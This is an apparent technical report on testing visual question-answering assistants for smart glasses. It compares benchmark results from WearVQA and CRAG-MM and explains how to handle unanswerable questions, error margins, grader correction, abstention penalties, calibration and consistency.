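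WearVQA's collectors photographed and filmed daily life with the glasses. The questions cover seven domains: text and documents, food and drink, landmarks and travel, shopping, plants, animals, and hobbies. The developers labelled six types of image fault, and 54% of the pictures have at least one. The collectors were told to include poor pictures, so this isn't a natural rate, though Chang and colleagues say it matches what they see in real use. The table gives the 2025 results for GPT-4o, the most accurate model in their main comparison.

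| Picture | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fault | 58.5% |
| Any fault | 45.5% |
| Low light | 58.5% |
| Cut off at the edge | 50.2% |
| Blurred | 46.3% |
| Rotated | 43.1% |
| Object partly hidden | 41.8% |
| Object too small in the frame | 30.9% |

Small objects caused the most trouble, as the food tin calculation would suggest. Low light did no harm. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because darkness hides distracting surroundings. The pictures may also not have been as dark as the darkest ones in Ferdous's experiment.

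Picture size can also affect scores. On 413 large pictures, Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 7.5 points when the long side went from 1,280 to 2,048 pixels, while GPT-4o lost 2.1. A tester should keep the original files but test at the size the product sends. The simplest way to match that size is to put the questions through the glasses themselves.

### Include questions that the picture cannot answer

Some photos don't show what the user is asking about, because the label faces away or a thumb covers the date. For 28.63% of VizWiz questions, at least half of the ten people asked for an answer replied that the image was unsuitable or the question unanswerable. In the 2020 edition, the share was 27% of the training questions and 32% of the validation questions, according to *Vision And Text Transformer For Predicting Answerability On Visual Question Answering* (2026). In the *Say It My Way* diary study,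 only 5.49% of interactions had a question that was still unanswerable at the end. Much of the difference is probably because an interaction in the diary study could include several pictures, whereas VizWiz allowed one.

The test must not reveal which questions are unanswerable. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested 11 models on questions about ordinary photographs, half of them unanswerable. Given only the picture and the question, the eight open models abstained on 11.4% of the unanswerable questions and the three closed models on 16.3%. When asked outright whether each question was answerable, the open models recognised 78.0% of the unanswerable ones and the closed models 94.9%. A test that offers "unanswerable" as an option therefore measures an ability that may never benefit the wearer.

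Pictures and wording can also reveal whether a question is answerable. In one part of TUBench, an older test, the developers made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. A simple classifier given only the images could pick out these questions with over 99% accuracy. In another test, MM-UPD, a classifier given only the text was right about 90% of the time. One way to avoid such clues is to ask the same question about matched pictures, such as "When does this expire?" about a tin with the date facing the camera and about the same tin turned round.

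The answerable question in each pair matters as much as the unanswerable one. In *VisionTrap* (2025), the model LLaVA recognised 96.7% of the unanswerable questions, but it also called nearly all the answerable ones unanswerable.

It also helps to record why the picture is insufficient. VizWiz distinguishes an unsuitable image from a question that the image doesn't answer, and *VB* (2026) uses codes for specific causes of poor visibility. If the picture is blurred, the assistant should say "Hold still and try again", but another picture of an unmarked parcel won't show who sent it.

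### Establish the true answers and the level of detail

VizWiz takes its reference answers from ten crowd workers per question, who saw only the picture. At least two gave exactly the same answer for 97.7% of questions, and more than three did for 72.83%. But agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct, because ten people looking at a blurred picture of a haworthia may well agree that it is an aloe. The person who takes the picture can provide a more reliable answer by keeping proof of what the object was, as in the record of the molasses bottle. If a second person then checks each reference answer against that proof, they will catch many of the mistakes before they affect a score.

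Some errors will remain in the test set. Chang and colleagues found minor inaccuracies in about 1.2% of WearVQA's entries, mostly in descriptive labels. If 2% of the reference answers in a test are wrong, a perfect assistant will score about 98%. This hardly matters when models score 50%, but it becomes important when a manufacturer claims 97%.

The tester also has to decide how exact an answer must be. Suppose a test includes 100 Border Terriers, and the assistant names the breed 60 times, says "a terrier" 15 times and names another breed 25 times. It scores 60% if only the breed counts, 75% if "terrier" is enough and 100% if the wearer only needs to know that the animal is a dog. The choice should depend on the use, since the breed matters to someone choosing a puppy but not to someone about to trip over the dog.

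The safest method is to write the acceptable answers before any assistant takes the test. These entries are invented:

| Question | Accept | Too general | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What breed is that dog?" | Border Terrier | Dog, terrier | Border Collie |
| "Is there an animal on the path?" | Yes, a dog, any breed of dog | None | No, a cat |
| "Which soup is this?" | Tomato and basil | Soup, tomato soup | Tomato and lentil |

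Scoring "too general" separately from "wrong" is worth the extra effort. If the user is looking at a terrier, the answer "a terrier" may still be useful without the exact breed, but "a Border Collie" would mislead them. A test that scores both answers the same doesn't reward the assistant for stopping at the level of detail it can support.

### Keep part of the set private

Once a test's questions and answers are public, a developer may train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model can then score well by remembering the answers. Chang and colleagues ask developers not to train on WearVQA, but they can't enforce this, so they published 1,500 of its 2,500 questions and kept the other 1,000 private. VizWiz's organisers keep the answers to 8,000 test questions secret and score entries online.

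A tester should choose the private questions at random, so that the two parts are equally hard. The tester should use only the public part to make adjustments, such as rewording the instructions to the model. If an assistant then scores 80% on the public questions and 65% on the private ones, memorised answers are a likely cause of the gap.

A private test set becomes less private with use, because every picture that goes through commercial glasses may reach the manufacturer's servers, where the tester has little control over it. The best remedy is to take some new pictures for each round and keep enough of the old ones to compare results before and after an update.

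### How to read WearVQA's scores

The ten models in Chang and colleagues' main comparison scored between 24% and 52%. These scores don't mean that smart glasses are wrong at least half the time, though a buyer could easily read them that way. The table lists six of the ten, all from 2025, and a later result from Jin and colleagues.

| Model | Date | All pictures | Good pictures | Poor pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
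| Qwen3.8-27B with tools | November 2026 | 51.9% | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 51.5% | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2025 | 45.4% | 50.4% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2025 | 45.1% | 51.1% | 39.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 42.4% | 45.9% | 39.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 33.9% | 42.6% | 26.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | 2025 | 23.9% | 26.9% | 21.3% |

The scores understate everyday accuracy because the developers removed every question that all the main models answered correctly. They don't say how many questions they removed this way, but they started with about 4,000 pictures. If each picture had one question and no questions were dropped for any other reason, GPT-4o would have scored about 69% before filtering and Phi-4-mini about 52%, and the filter would have widened the gap between them from 17 points to 28. These figures are only illustrative, because some pictures may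 have had several questions or none.

Every question in WearVQA is also answerable. The test therefore can't reveal whether an assistant invents an expiry date when the label faces away.

Finally, the grading instructions count "I don't know" as a failure, the same as a wrong name, so GPT-4o's remaining 48.5% is not its wrong-answer rate. A model can only gain by guessing when it is unsure. The instructions also fail some correct answers for style. "There is a cat" passes, but "The image has a cat" fails because it treats the wearer's view as a picture.

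The near tie between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-4o is mildly encouraging, since the newer model is small enough to run on two graphics cards. We can infer little from it about the best assistants of late 2026, which use larger models. They need a new test, preferably on CRAG-MM, which penalises wrong answers, or on a set built for the intended use.

### How many questions are enough

A score from a sample of questions is an estimate. If a fraction *p* of *n* unrelated questions get a correct answer, the margin of error is about *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), where *z* is 1.645 for 90% confidence and 1.96 for 95%. The margin is widest when *p* is one half, which for 220 questions gives 1.645 × √(0.25 ÷ 220), or about 5.5 points at 90% confidence. WearVQA sets a minimum of 220 questions for nearly every category. The exception, predicting what will happen next, has 65 questions and a margin of about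 10 points.

| Questions | Margin at 90% confidence | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.6 points | 13.9 points |
| 100 | 8.2 points | 9.8 points |
| 220 | 5.5 points | 6.6 points |
| 400 | 4.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 1,000 | 2.6 points | 3.1 points |
| 2,500 | 1.6 points | 2.0 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. A tester who wants separate results for plants, products and printed text needs a few hundred questions for each, since a large total doesn't make the result for a small category any more precise. Rare but dangerous errors need a different calculation, which appears later in this report.

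*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using this formula with fewer than a few hundred questions. The formula fails most obviously when scores are close to 0% or 100%. If an assistant gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, even though 20 questions can't show that the assistant is always right. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that online calculators offer, runs from 84% to 100% for the same result.

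The formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to correct for groups of questions that share a source, and on one reading test the corrected margin was three times as wide. Suppose a test asks 220 questions about photos of 44 supermarket shelves, five per photo. If a dark photo spoils all five answers, the test effectively has only 44 questions, and the margin at 90% confidence grows from 5.5 points to 12.4. Photographing more shelves is much better than asking more questions about each one. Repeating a question ten times helps show whether an error is stable, but the repeats don't count as ten separate questions.

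Small gaps between models are often noise. *evalci* (2026) makes this point about 2-point gaps on tests of a few thousand questions, and Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-4o differ by only 0.4 points.

A comparison is more precise if both assistants answer the same questions, and Miller recommends analysing the difference question by question. Suppose assistant A gets 130 of 220 questions right and assistant B gets 115, a gap of 6.8 percentage points. If the results are treated as two separate tests, the gap has a margin of error of 9.3 points at 95% confidence and could be due to chance. If A alone was right on 30 questions, B alone on 15, and both were right or both wrong on the rest, the question-by-question analysis reduces the margin to 5.9 points, so A is probably better. This extra precision requires no additional questions, only a record of how each assistant did on each one.

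### Reweight the results to match the use

An assistant's overall score depends partly on the mix of questions in the test. A tester can adapt the score to a particular use by multiplying the accuracy on each type of question by that type's share of everyday questions, then adding the results. The table shows this calculation for two invented wearers, using GPT-4o's WearVQA scores.

| Type of question | GPT-4o accuracy | Gardener's share | Shopper's share |
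|---|---|---|---|
| What an object is | 57.2% | 60% | 20% |
| How to do something, or what a tool is for | 69.4% | 30% | 0% |
| What a text says | 51.3% | 10% | 40% |
| Sums, such as a price after a discount | 30.5% | 0% | 40% |
| **Weighted accuracy** | | **60.3%** | **44.2%** |

The gardener's figure is 0.60 × 57.2 + 0.30 × 69.4 + 0.10 × 51.3 = 60.3%. The published figure for the same model is 51.5%, which is a poor estimate for either wearer. Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. The shopper's figure is based on only about 800 of the questions, so its margin of error at 95% confidence is 3.7 points, compared with 2 for the whole set.

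The share of unanswerable questions can matter even more. He and Chen's three closed models attempted 98.0% of the answerable questions and abstained on 16.3% of the unanswerable ones. With equal numbers of each, they made the right choice between answering and abstaining 57% of the time. With VizWiz's 28.63% unanswerable, that would rise to 75%, and with the diary study's 5.49% it would be 94%. The models' behaviour is identical in all three cases. (These figures don't measure whether the answers were correct.)

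Reweighting can't make WearVQA a good test for the blind users, because it has no category for open descriptions, which appeared in 40% of their interactions. The tester should also set the weights before seeing any results, since a manufacturer free to choose them afterward could make most assistants look good.

### Grade with another model, and audit it

Checking thousands of free-form answers by hand is slow, so testers often have another model compare each answer with the reference. WearVQA uses GPT-4o for this. People checked 10% of the responses and agreed with GPT-4o's grades 96% of the time. In that audit, GPT-4o passed 4.5% of the wrong answers and, by calculation from the other published figures, failed about 3% of the right ones. That is good enough for a rough comparison, though GPT-4o also graded its own answers.

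An inaccurate grader distorts scores in a predictable way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader that passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. With that grader, an assistant that is right 60% of the time would score 0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 30% = 66%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%. The weaker assistant's score is too high and the stronger one's is too low, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 18.

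Knowing the grader's two success rates, a tester can reverse this:

corrected accuracy = (raw score + share of wrong answers failed − 1) ÷ (share of right answers passed + share of wrong answers failed − 1)

This gives (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.60 for the weak assistant, which is the true figure. It changes GPT-4o's score on WearVQA from 51.5% to about 51%, so the grader's errors have little effect there.

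The two success rates come from an audit in which people grade a random sample of the answers without seeing the automatic verdict or the assistant's name. The sample must include enough right and enough wrong answers, because each kind determines one of the rates. The audit also adds uncertainty. With a grader as good as WearVQA's and an audit of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the margin of error on a 2,500-question test at 95% confidence grows from 2 points to roughly 4. Beyond a certain point, hand-grading more answers improves precision more than adding questions.

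The grading model needs a separate audit for each assistant, because its accuracy can differ between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had one model grade two others on biology questions. On a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect), the grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Applying the correction calculated for one model to both can make the worse model appear clearly better. The study used text questions, but there is no reason to expect the problem to be absent with picture questions. A grader might favor a longer or more fluent answer whether or not it names the right plant.

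The tester should repeat the audit whenever the grading model or its instructions change. It also helps to read each disputed answer, because some disputes will come from errors in the reference answers. The instructions should require separate verdicts on correctness and style, and a separate label for abstentions. A single pass-or-fail mark loses these distinctions, and recovering them later means grading every answer again.

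## Scoring correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions

Most tests report accuracy, which gives an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer and so doesn't show how often the wearer would be misled. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test with text questions, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B were both right 38.8% of the time. But Llama was wrong 30.0% of the time and abstained on about 31% of questions, while Gemma was wrong 58.7% of the time and hardly ever abstained.

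### What CRAG-MM asks and how it scores

Among public tests that separate wrong answers from abstentions, *CRAG-MM*, which Meta published in October 2025, is the most useful for pictures from smart glasses. It contains 7,943 images, 6,462 single questions and 1,956 conversations of two to six turns (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Of the images, 6,248 are egocentric and the rest are ordinary public photographs. The developers asked for 15% of the egocentric pictures to be dark, blurred, cut off, partly hidden or rotated. For part of the collection, they also chose the objects in advance to include famous, moderately known and obscure ones.

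The easiest questions in CRAG-MM ask for something visible in the picture, such as the brand of a milk carton, but only 462 of the single questions are of this kind. The others need outside facts ("what's the price of this sofa on Amazon"), a comparison, or reasoning about, for example, whether a dryer would work in Europe. A wrong answer can therefore be a misidentification or a false statement about a correctly identified object, and the score doesn't distinguish the two.

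The test comes with its own index of 68,000 pictures and a collection of 800,000 web pages to search. The index covers 93% of the objects in the questions, but a search with the whole picture finds only 52% of them. Cropping the picture by hand raises this to 58%.

A right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The average is the truthfulness score, which the developers report as a percentage. A conversation ends after two failures in a row, on the assumption that a real user would give up. The remaining turns count as abstentions.

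GPT-4o grades the answers. Wang and colleagues put its accuracy at 99.1%, but this overstates how well it grades attempted answers. By calculation from the other published figures, roughly 86% of the answers in the audit were abstentions, which are easy to recognise. GPT-4o did not accept about 9% of the correct answers, and nearly a third of the answers it marked wrong were not wrong. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25*, also found the automatic grading much stricter than human grading. Their team won the prize for egocentric questions in a competition based on CRAG-MM.

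Faulty reference answers also distort results more under this kind of scoring. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, which uses the same three grades for text questions, estimates that about 3% of that test's items have errors. On a test with that error rate, a perfect assistant would lose 3 points of accuracy but 6 points of truthfulness.

### Results on CRAG-MM

The table gives results for single questions. All are from 2025 except the last, which is from *PixSearch* (Kim, Tao and colleagues, October 2026).

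| System | Search | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Its maker's web search | 62.7% | 6.8% | 30.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its maker's web search | 58.2% | 3.1% | 38.7% | 19.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Its maker's web search | 45.7% | 5.8% | 48.5% | −2.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | CRAG-MM's tools | 48.7% | 34.1% | 17.2% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 37.4% | 43.7% | 19.0% | 18.4% |
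| Winning competition team | CRAG-MM's tools | 29.3% | 61.2% | 9.6% | 19.7% |
| PixSearch-13B | CRAG-MM's tools | 36.9% | 21.6% | 40.7% | −3.8% |

The winning team's system has the lowest accuracy here but is also the least likely to give a wrong answer. Its score comes from the private part of the data, which includes two subject areas missing from the public part, while the other 2025 systems answered questions from the public part. The testers told GPT-5 to say "I don't know" when unsure but didn't tell it the penalty for a wrong answer, whereas the competitors built their systems around that penalty. Nakamizo, Miyazato and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Multiple Hallucination Detectors Trained on VLLM Internal Representations*, say that their fifth-placed system gave up some right answers to avoid wrong ones.

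Systems with very different rates of correct and wrong answers can also get similar truthfulness scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the winning team scored almost the same, but Gemini was right twice as often and wrong four times as often. An assistant that never answered would score 0, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 and PixSearch. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) point out in *AA-Omniscience* that the text test described earlier, which uses the same formula, would have ranked a model that abstained from every question fourth of the 36 they tested.

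Poor pictures lowered truthfulness by up to 46% among the leading systems. Low light and partly hidden objects were the hardest conditions, with best scores of 20% and 24%. The winning team's results were fairly stable across picture conditions. When the picture contained no helpful text, truthfulness fell by up to 37%. In WearVQA, however, low light did not hurt performance, so a buyer shouldn't treat either test's low-light result as conclusive.

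The systems also did much worse on little-known objects. *CRAG-MM-Diagnostics* (Oh, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2026) examined this on 1,149 of the questions, using visits to an object's Wikipedia page as a measure of fame. Models named an object correctly more often when its page had more visits, with an average correlation of 0.31. This correlation is moderate, so fame alone doesn't predict which objects a model will get right.

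In conversations, GPT-5 was right on 70.0% of turns, abstained on 3.9% and was wrong on 26.1%. These results may look better because the first questions were simpler by design. Even the best system had 27% of its conversations cut short.

More recently, Oh and colleagues raised GPT-5's accuracy from 48.9% without search to 62.2% by cropping the picture to the object before searching. They scored answers only as correct or not correct, so it is unclear whether the gain came from fewer wrong answers or fewer abstentions. GPT-5 failed to name about 40% of the objects when asked, but supplying the name in a text question removed only 20.9% of its errors, which suggests that most of its mistakes on CRAG-MM are about facts.

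Kim and colleagues report the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Their system, PixSearch, was wrong on 40.7% of questions when it searched with a chosen region of the picture, compared with 50.5% when it searched with the whole picture. It was wrong 44.7% of the time on egocentric images and 35.4% of the time on ordinary ones. Although PixSearch is recent, it builds on a small model from 2023, so its results aren't a guide to the leading assistants of late 2026.

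### What a wrong answer costs

GPT-5 answered 93.2% of the questions, and about 67% of those answers were right (62.7 ÷ 93.2). The winning team's system answered only 38.9%, but about 75% of those answers were right (29.3 ÷ 38.9). A wearer could trust the winning system's answers somewhat more but would hear far fewer of them.

Which system is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*k*, so that at *k* = 3 one wrong answer cancels out three right ones. Over 100 questions, GPT-5 scores 62.7 − 30.5*k* and the winning team's more cautious system scores 29.3 − 9.6*k*. The two scores are equal when *k* = (62.7 − 29.3) ÷ (30.5 − 9.6), or about 1.6, and the cautious system scores higher at any larger penalty.

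GPT-5 Mini with search makes the comparison more interesting:

| Penalty *k* | GPT-5 | GPT-5 Mini with search | Winning team | Never answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **62.7** | 48.7 | 29.3 | 0 |
| 1 | **32.2** | 31.5 | 19.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.7 | **14.3** | 10.1 | 0 |
| 3 | −28.8 | −2.9 | **0.5** | 0 |
| 4 | −59.3 | −20.1 | −9.1 | **0** |

GPT-5 is the best choice when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 1.05, GPT-5 Mini is best from there to about 2.6, and the winning team's system is best from 2.6 to about 3.05. Above that, a wearer with questions like these would be better off using none of them. The 1.05 threshold is more reliable than the 2.6 one because GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini answered the same public questions.

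Correcting for the strict grader with the formula from the previous section changes these figures slightly. GPT-5 would be right on about 67% of questions and wrong on about 27%. If the same correction applies to the winning team, the two systems would score the same at a penalty of about 1.8 instead of 1.6.

The penalty also determines when an assistant should answer a particular question. The scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues, described earlier, starts from the required confidence and gives the penalty. Starting from the penalty instead, an answer with a probability *p* of being right is worth giving when

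*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) > 0, which rearranges to *p* > *k* ÷ (1 + *k*).

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, as in CRAG-MM, an answer needs a better than 50% chance of being right to score higher on average than abstaining. The threshold rises to about 62% at a penalty of 1.6 and 95% at a penalty of 19.

The rule assumes that an abstention loses no points. That is reasonable when the wearer can read the label or ask a shop assistant, but less so for a blind person alone in a kitchen. If an abstention loses *a* points, the required probability falls to (*k* − *a*) ÷ (1 + *k*). With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, deducting 1 point for an abstention lowers the required probability from 75% to 50%. A tester should set both penalties before seeing the results, ideally by asking users how many right answers they would give up to avoid one wrong one.

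### Two figures called the hallucination rate

"Hallucination rate" can refer to two different rates. Wang and colleagues use it for the wrong-answer rate, the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues use it for the guessing rate introduced earlier, which leaves correct answers out of the total. The table shows both rates, calculated from CRAG-MM's results, along with the share of given answers that were wrong.

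| Figure | GPT-5 with search | Winning team | Llama 3.2 90B, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 62.7% | 29.3% | 28.2% |
| Wrong-answer rate | 30.5% | 9.6% | 32.8% |
| Guessing rate | 82% | 14% | 46% |
| Wrong among answers given | 33% | 25% | 54% |

For GPT-5, the guessing rate is 30.5 ÷ (30.5 + 6.8), or about 82%. For the winning team, it is 9.6 ÷ (9.6 + 61.2), or about 14%.

Comparing "hallucination rates" calculated in different ways can make GPT-5 look worse or better than it should, even when each figure is correct. Putting its 82% beside the winning team's 9.6% makes its rate look more than eight times as high, when on the same measure it is about three times as high. Putting its 30.5% beside Llama's 46% makes GPT-5 look much better than Llama, but on the same measure the two models are only about two points apart.

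Even with matching definitions, assistants can rank differently depending on which rate is used. GPT-5 has a slightly lower wrong-answer rate than Llama but a much higher guessing rate. It answers most questions correctly and guesses on nearly all of the few it can't answer. An assistant that got 98 of 100 questions right and the other two wrong would have a guessing rate of 100%, though most people would be very happy with it.

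The wrong-answer rate is usually more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a product, because it measures how often a question gets a false answer. The guessing rate better shows what a model does when it lacks the answer. In Kalai and colleagues' example, o4-mini was right on 24% of text questions and wrong on 75%, while a newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right on 22% and wrong on 26%. Their guessing rates were about 99% and 33%. The two models were about equally accurate, but the newer one abstained far more often when it lacked the answer.

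*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) gives a third definition of a hallucination, as an answer to a question on which the model should have abstained. The resulting rate doesn't measure wrong answers to answerable questions, so a report should always give the formula next to the rate.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

The rule for when to answer works only if the assistant can estimate reasonably well how likely its answer is to be right. If a product gives a confidence figure, a tester can compare that figure with how often the answers are correct.

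The usual measure is calibration error. The tester groups answers with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose assistant A states 90% confidence in five answers and gets four right, and states 60% confidence in another five and gets two right. The first group has a gap of 90 − 80 = 10 points and the second a gap of 60 − 40 = 20 points. The calibration error is the average, 15 points.

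Assistant B is also right on six of its ten answers, but it states 60% confidence every time. Its calibration error is therefore zero, although a constant figure doesn't help identify the wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the same weakness.

The Brier score partly corrects for it. The tester squares the difference between each answer's stated confidence and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), then averages the squares. A right answer at 90% confidence adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one 0.36. Assistant A's total is 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 2.25, which divided by its ten answers gives a score of 0.225.

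| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 15 points | 0 points | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one (ties count half) | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1 |

A is better on the Brier score and on the measure in the last row, which Ferdous used for the food photographs. *CALIBER* (2026) reports all three measures for this reason. Giving the direction of the error also helps. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) subtracts average confidence from accuracy. For A, this gives 60 − 75 = −15 points, where the minus sign means overconfidence.

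Some real models behave much like B, but their nearly constant confidence is less accurate. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered only 55.6% of 2,000 picture questions correctly, though its internal confidence stayed close to 0.999. A rule to answer only above 90% confidence would have let every wrong answer through.

An average over all questions can also hide a group with very poor calibration. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on yes-or-no questions about dialogues. In one condition, the overall calibration error was about 17 points, but it was 6 points when the right answer was "yes" and 48 when it was "no". The model leaned towards "yes", so it was confidently wrong when the right answer was "no". A tester of camera assistants could look for the same pattern with questions such as "Is there any milk left?" A low calibration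 error does not prove that the confidence comes from the picture, as Yang and colleagues found when they swapped the image descriptions.

### Error against coverage

Confidence scores are most useful if they let the assistant withhold its worst answers. To measure this, the tester ranks the answers from most to least confident and finds the error rate among those above each possible cut-off. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1957 and by El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010.

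Suppose an assistant answers ten questions with confidences of 98, 95, 92, 88, 85, 75, 70, 60, 50 and 40%, and the answers at 85, 60 and 40% are wrong.

| Lowest confidence it may answer at | Coverage | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 40% | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| 85% | 50% | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 70% | 70% | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| 60% | 80% | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| 40% | 100% | 3 of 10 (30%) |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the error-coverage curve. A buyer who accepts up to 15% errors could have 70% coverage, while one who accepts none could have only 40%. The tester can summarise the curve by averaging the error rates at all ten levels of coverage, which here gives about 13%. If the confidence figures were unrelated to correctness, the average would be about 30%, the same as the overall error rate.

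*Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2022) applied this method to questions about pictures. More accurate models tended to have better curves, but higher accuracy did not guarantee more coverage at a low error rate. According to *Selective "Selective Prediction"* (2024), an older model called BLIP2 could keep its errors to 10% only by answering fewer than 4% of the questions, which meant withholding 94% of its correct answers.

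Choosing the cut-off requires a second set of questions. *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023) warns that a cut-off chosen for a certain error rate doesn't produce the same rate on different kinds of picture. A developer who sets it using tidy web photographs should therefore expect a different error rate on pictures taken with smart glasses.

Most commercial assistants don't report their confidence, so an outsider can measure the error rate at only one level of coverage. On CRAG-MM, GPT-5 answered 93% of questions with a 33% error rate, and the winning team's system answered 39% with a 25% error rate. These results don't show that the winning team's system is better at recognising its own mistakes, because GPT-5's error rate might have been well below 25% if it had answered only the 39% of questions it was most confident about.

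One way to get more data points is to run the test several times with different instructions, such as "answer only if you are more than 50% confident", then 75%, then 90%. Kalai and colleagues suggest comparing right and wrong answers across such levels. As the required confidence rises, the assistant should abstain more and a larger share of its remaining answers should be right, but this may not happen. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier method of training models to follow confidence targets failed to make them behave differently at different targets.

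### When the assistant only says "probably"

A voice assistant is more likely to say "probably" than "70%". *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists three ways to turn such phrases into numbers. People can assign a value to each phrase, the tester can derive values from a sample of graded answers, or another model can judge each phrase in context. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) tried the first two, using a survey of 123 people for the first and, for the second, the accuracy of answers given with each phrase on a separate set of questions.

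Survey values show what a listener is likely to understand by a phrase, while measured accuracy shows how often this particular assistant is right when it uses the phrase. In the earlier example, an assistant gave 100 answers and hedged 25 of them, including 15 of its 20 errors. If every hedge was "probably", answers with that word were right 40% of the time (10 of 25), while plain answers were right about 93% of the time (70 of 75).

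A listener would likely take "probably" to mean more than 40%. The ten-step scale in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) puts "likely" at 60 to 70%. If "probably" counts as 65%, the hedged answers have a gap of 25 points. If a plain statement counts as 100%, the plain answers have a gap of about 7 points, and the overall calibration error is about 11 points. If a plain statement counts as 95%, the overall error is 7.5 points. The result depends heavily on the values chosen, so the report should list them.

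Some words for likelihood can't be represented well by a single number. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review of 20 studies in which people broadly agreed on the meaning of most such words but not on "possible". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead gives each phrase a spread of values, though these come from AI models' judgements rather than from listeners.

A tester can also avoid numbers altogether and check only whether hedges fall on the wrong answers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) uses a measure called Yule's Y, which is 0 if hedging has no connection with being wrong and 1 if it separates right from wrong answers perfectly. For the example, it is

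(√(70 × 15) − √(5 × 10)) ÷ (√(70 × 15) + √(5 × 10)) = 0.64.

The first product is the number of plain right answers times the number of hedged wrong ones, and the second is the number of plain wrong answers times the number of hedged right ones. This method seems the best choice for most product tests because it doesn't require guessing what "probably" means. It fails if the assistant hedges every answer or none, but then the assistant's wording doesn't help the wearer anyway.

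In either method, the grader should record the object named and any expression of doubt separately. If the object is a bottle of molasses, "It's probably soy sauce" is a hedged wrong answer. "I can't tell, but it might be soy sauce" could be scored as a wrong answer or an abstention, so the tester needs a rule for it before grading starts. The tester can then count confident errors separately. The example has five, a quarter of all the wrong answers.

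### Repeated and reworded questions

Scoring an assistant on a single test run assumes that it would give the same answers every time. In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026), the researchers sent Gemini 2.5 Pro identical requests five times. Its accuracy averaged 73.0%, and the best and worst runs differed by 7 percentage points. With the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, between 16% and 37% of the 43 video clips got different verdicts in different runs, depending on the set-up. These were yes-or-no verdicts on difficult material, so an assistant identifying soup tins should be more consistent.

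Besides average accuracy, the same paper reports the share of clips that the model got right in all three runs of a set-up. Suppose an assistant averages 70% accuracy over three runs. If it gets the same questions right each time, it is right in all three runs on 70% of them. If each answer has an independent 70% chance of being right, that share is only about 34% (0.7³). This difference matters to a wearer who asks about the same medicine every morning and needs the answer to be right every time.

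Another measure is consistency, which *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines as the share of ten attempts that give the most common answer. The molasses bottle was identified as "soy sauce" in seven of ten attempts, so consistency was 70% even though that answer was wrong. High consistency is therefore desirable only when accuracy is also high. Ten attempts also give only a rough figure. When *VLM-UQBench* (2026) drew a second set of ten answers to questions about VizWiz photographs, the correlation between the first and second sets of scores was as low as 0.52 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

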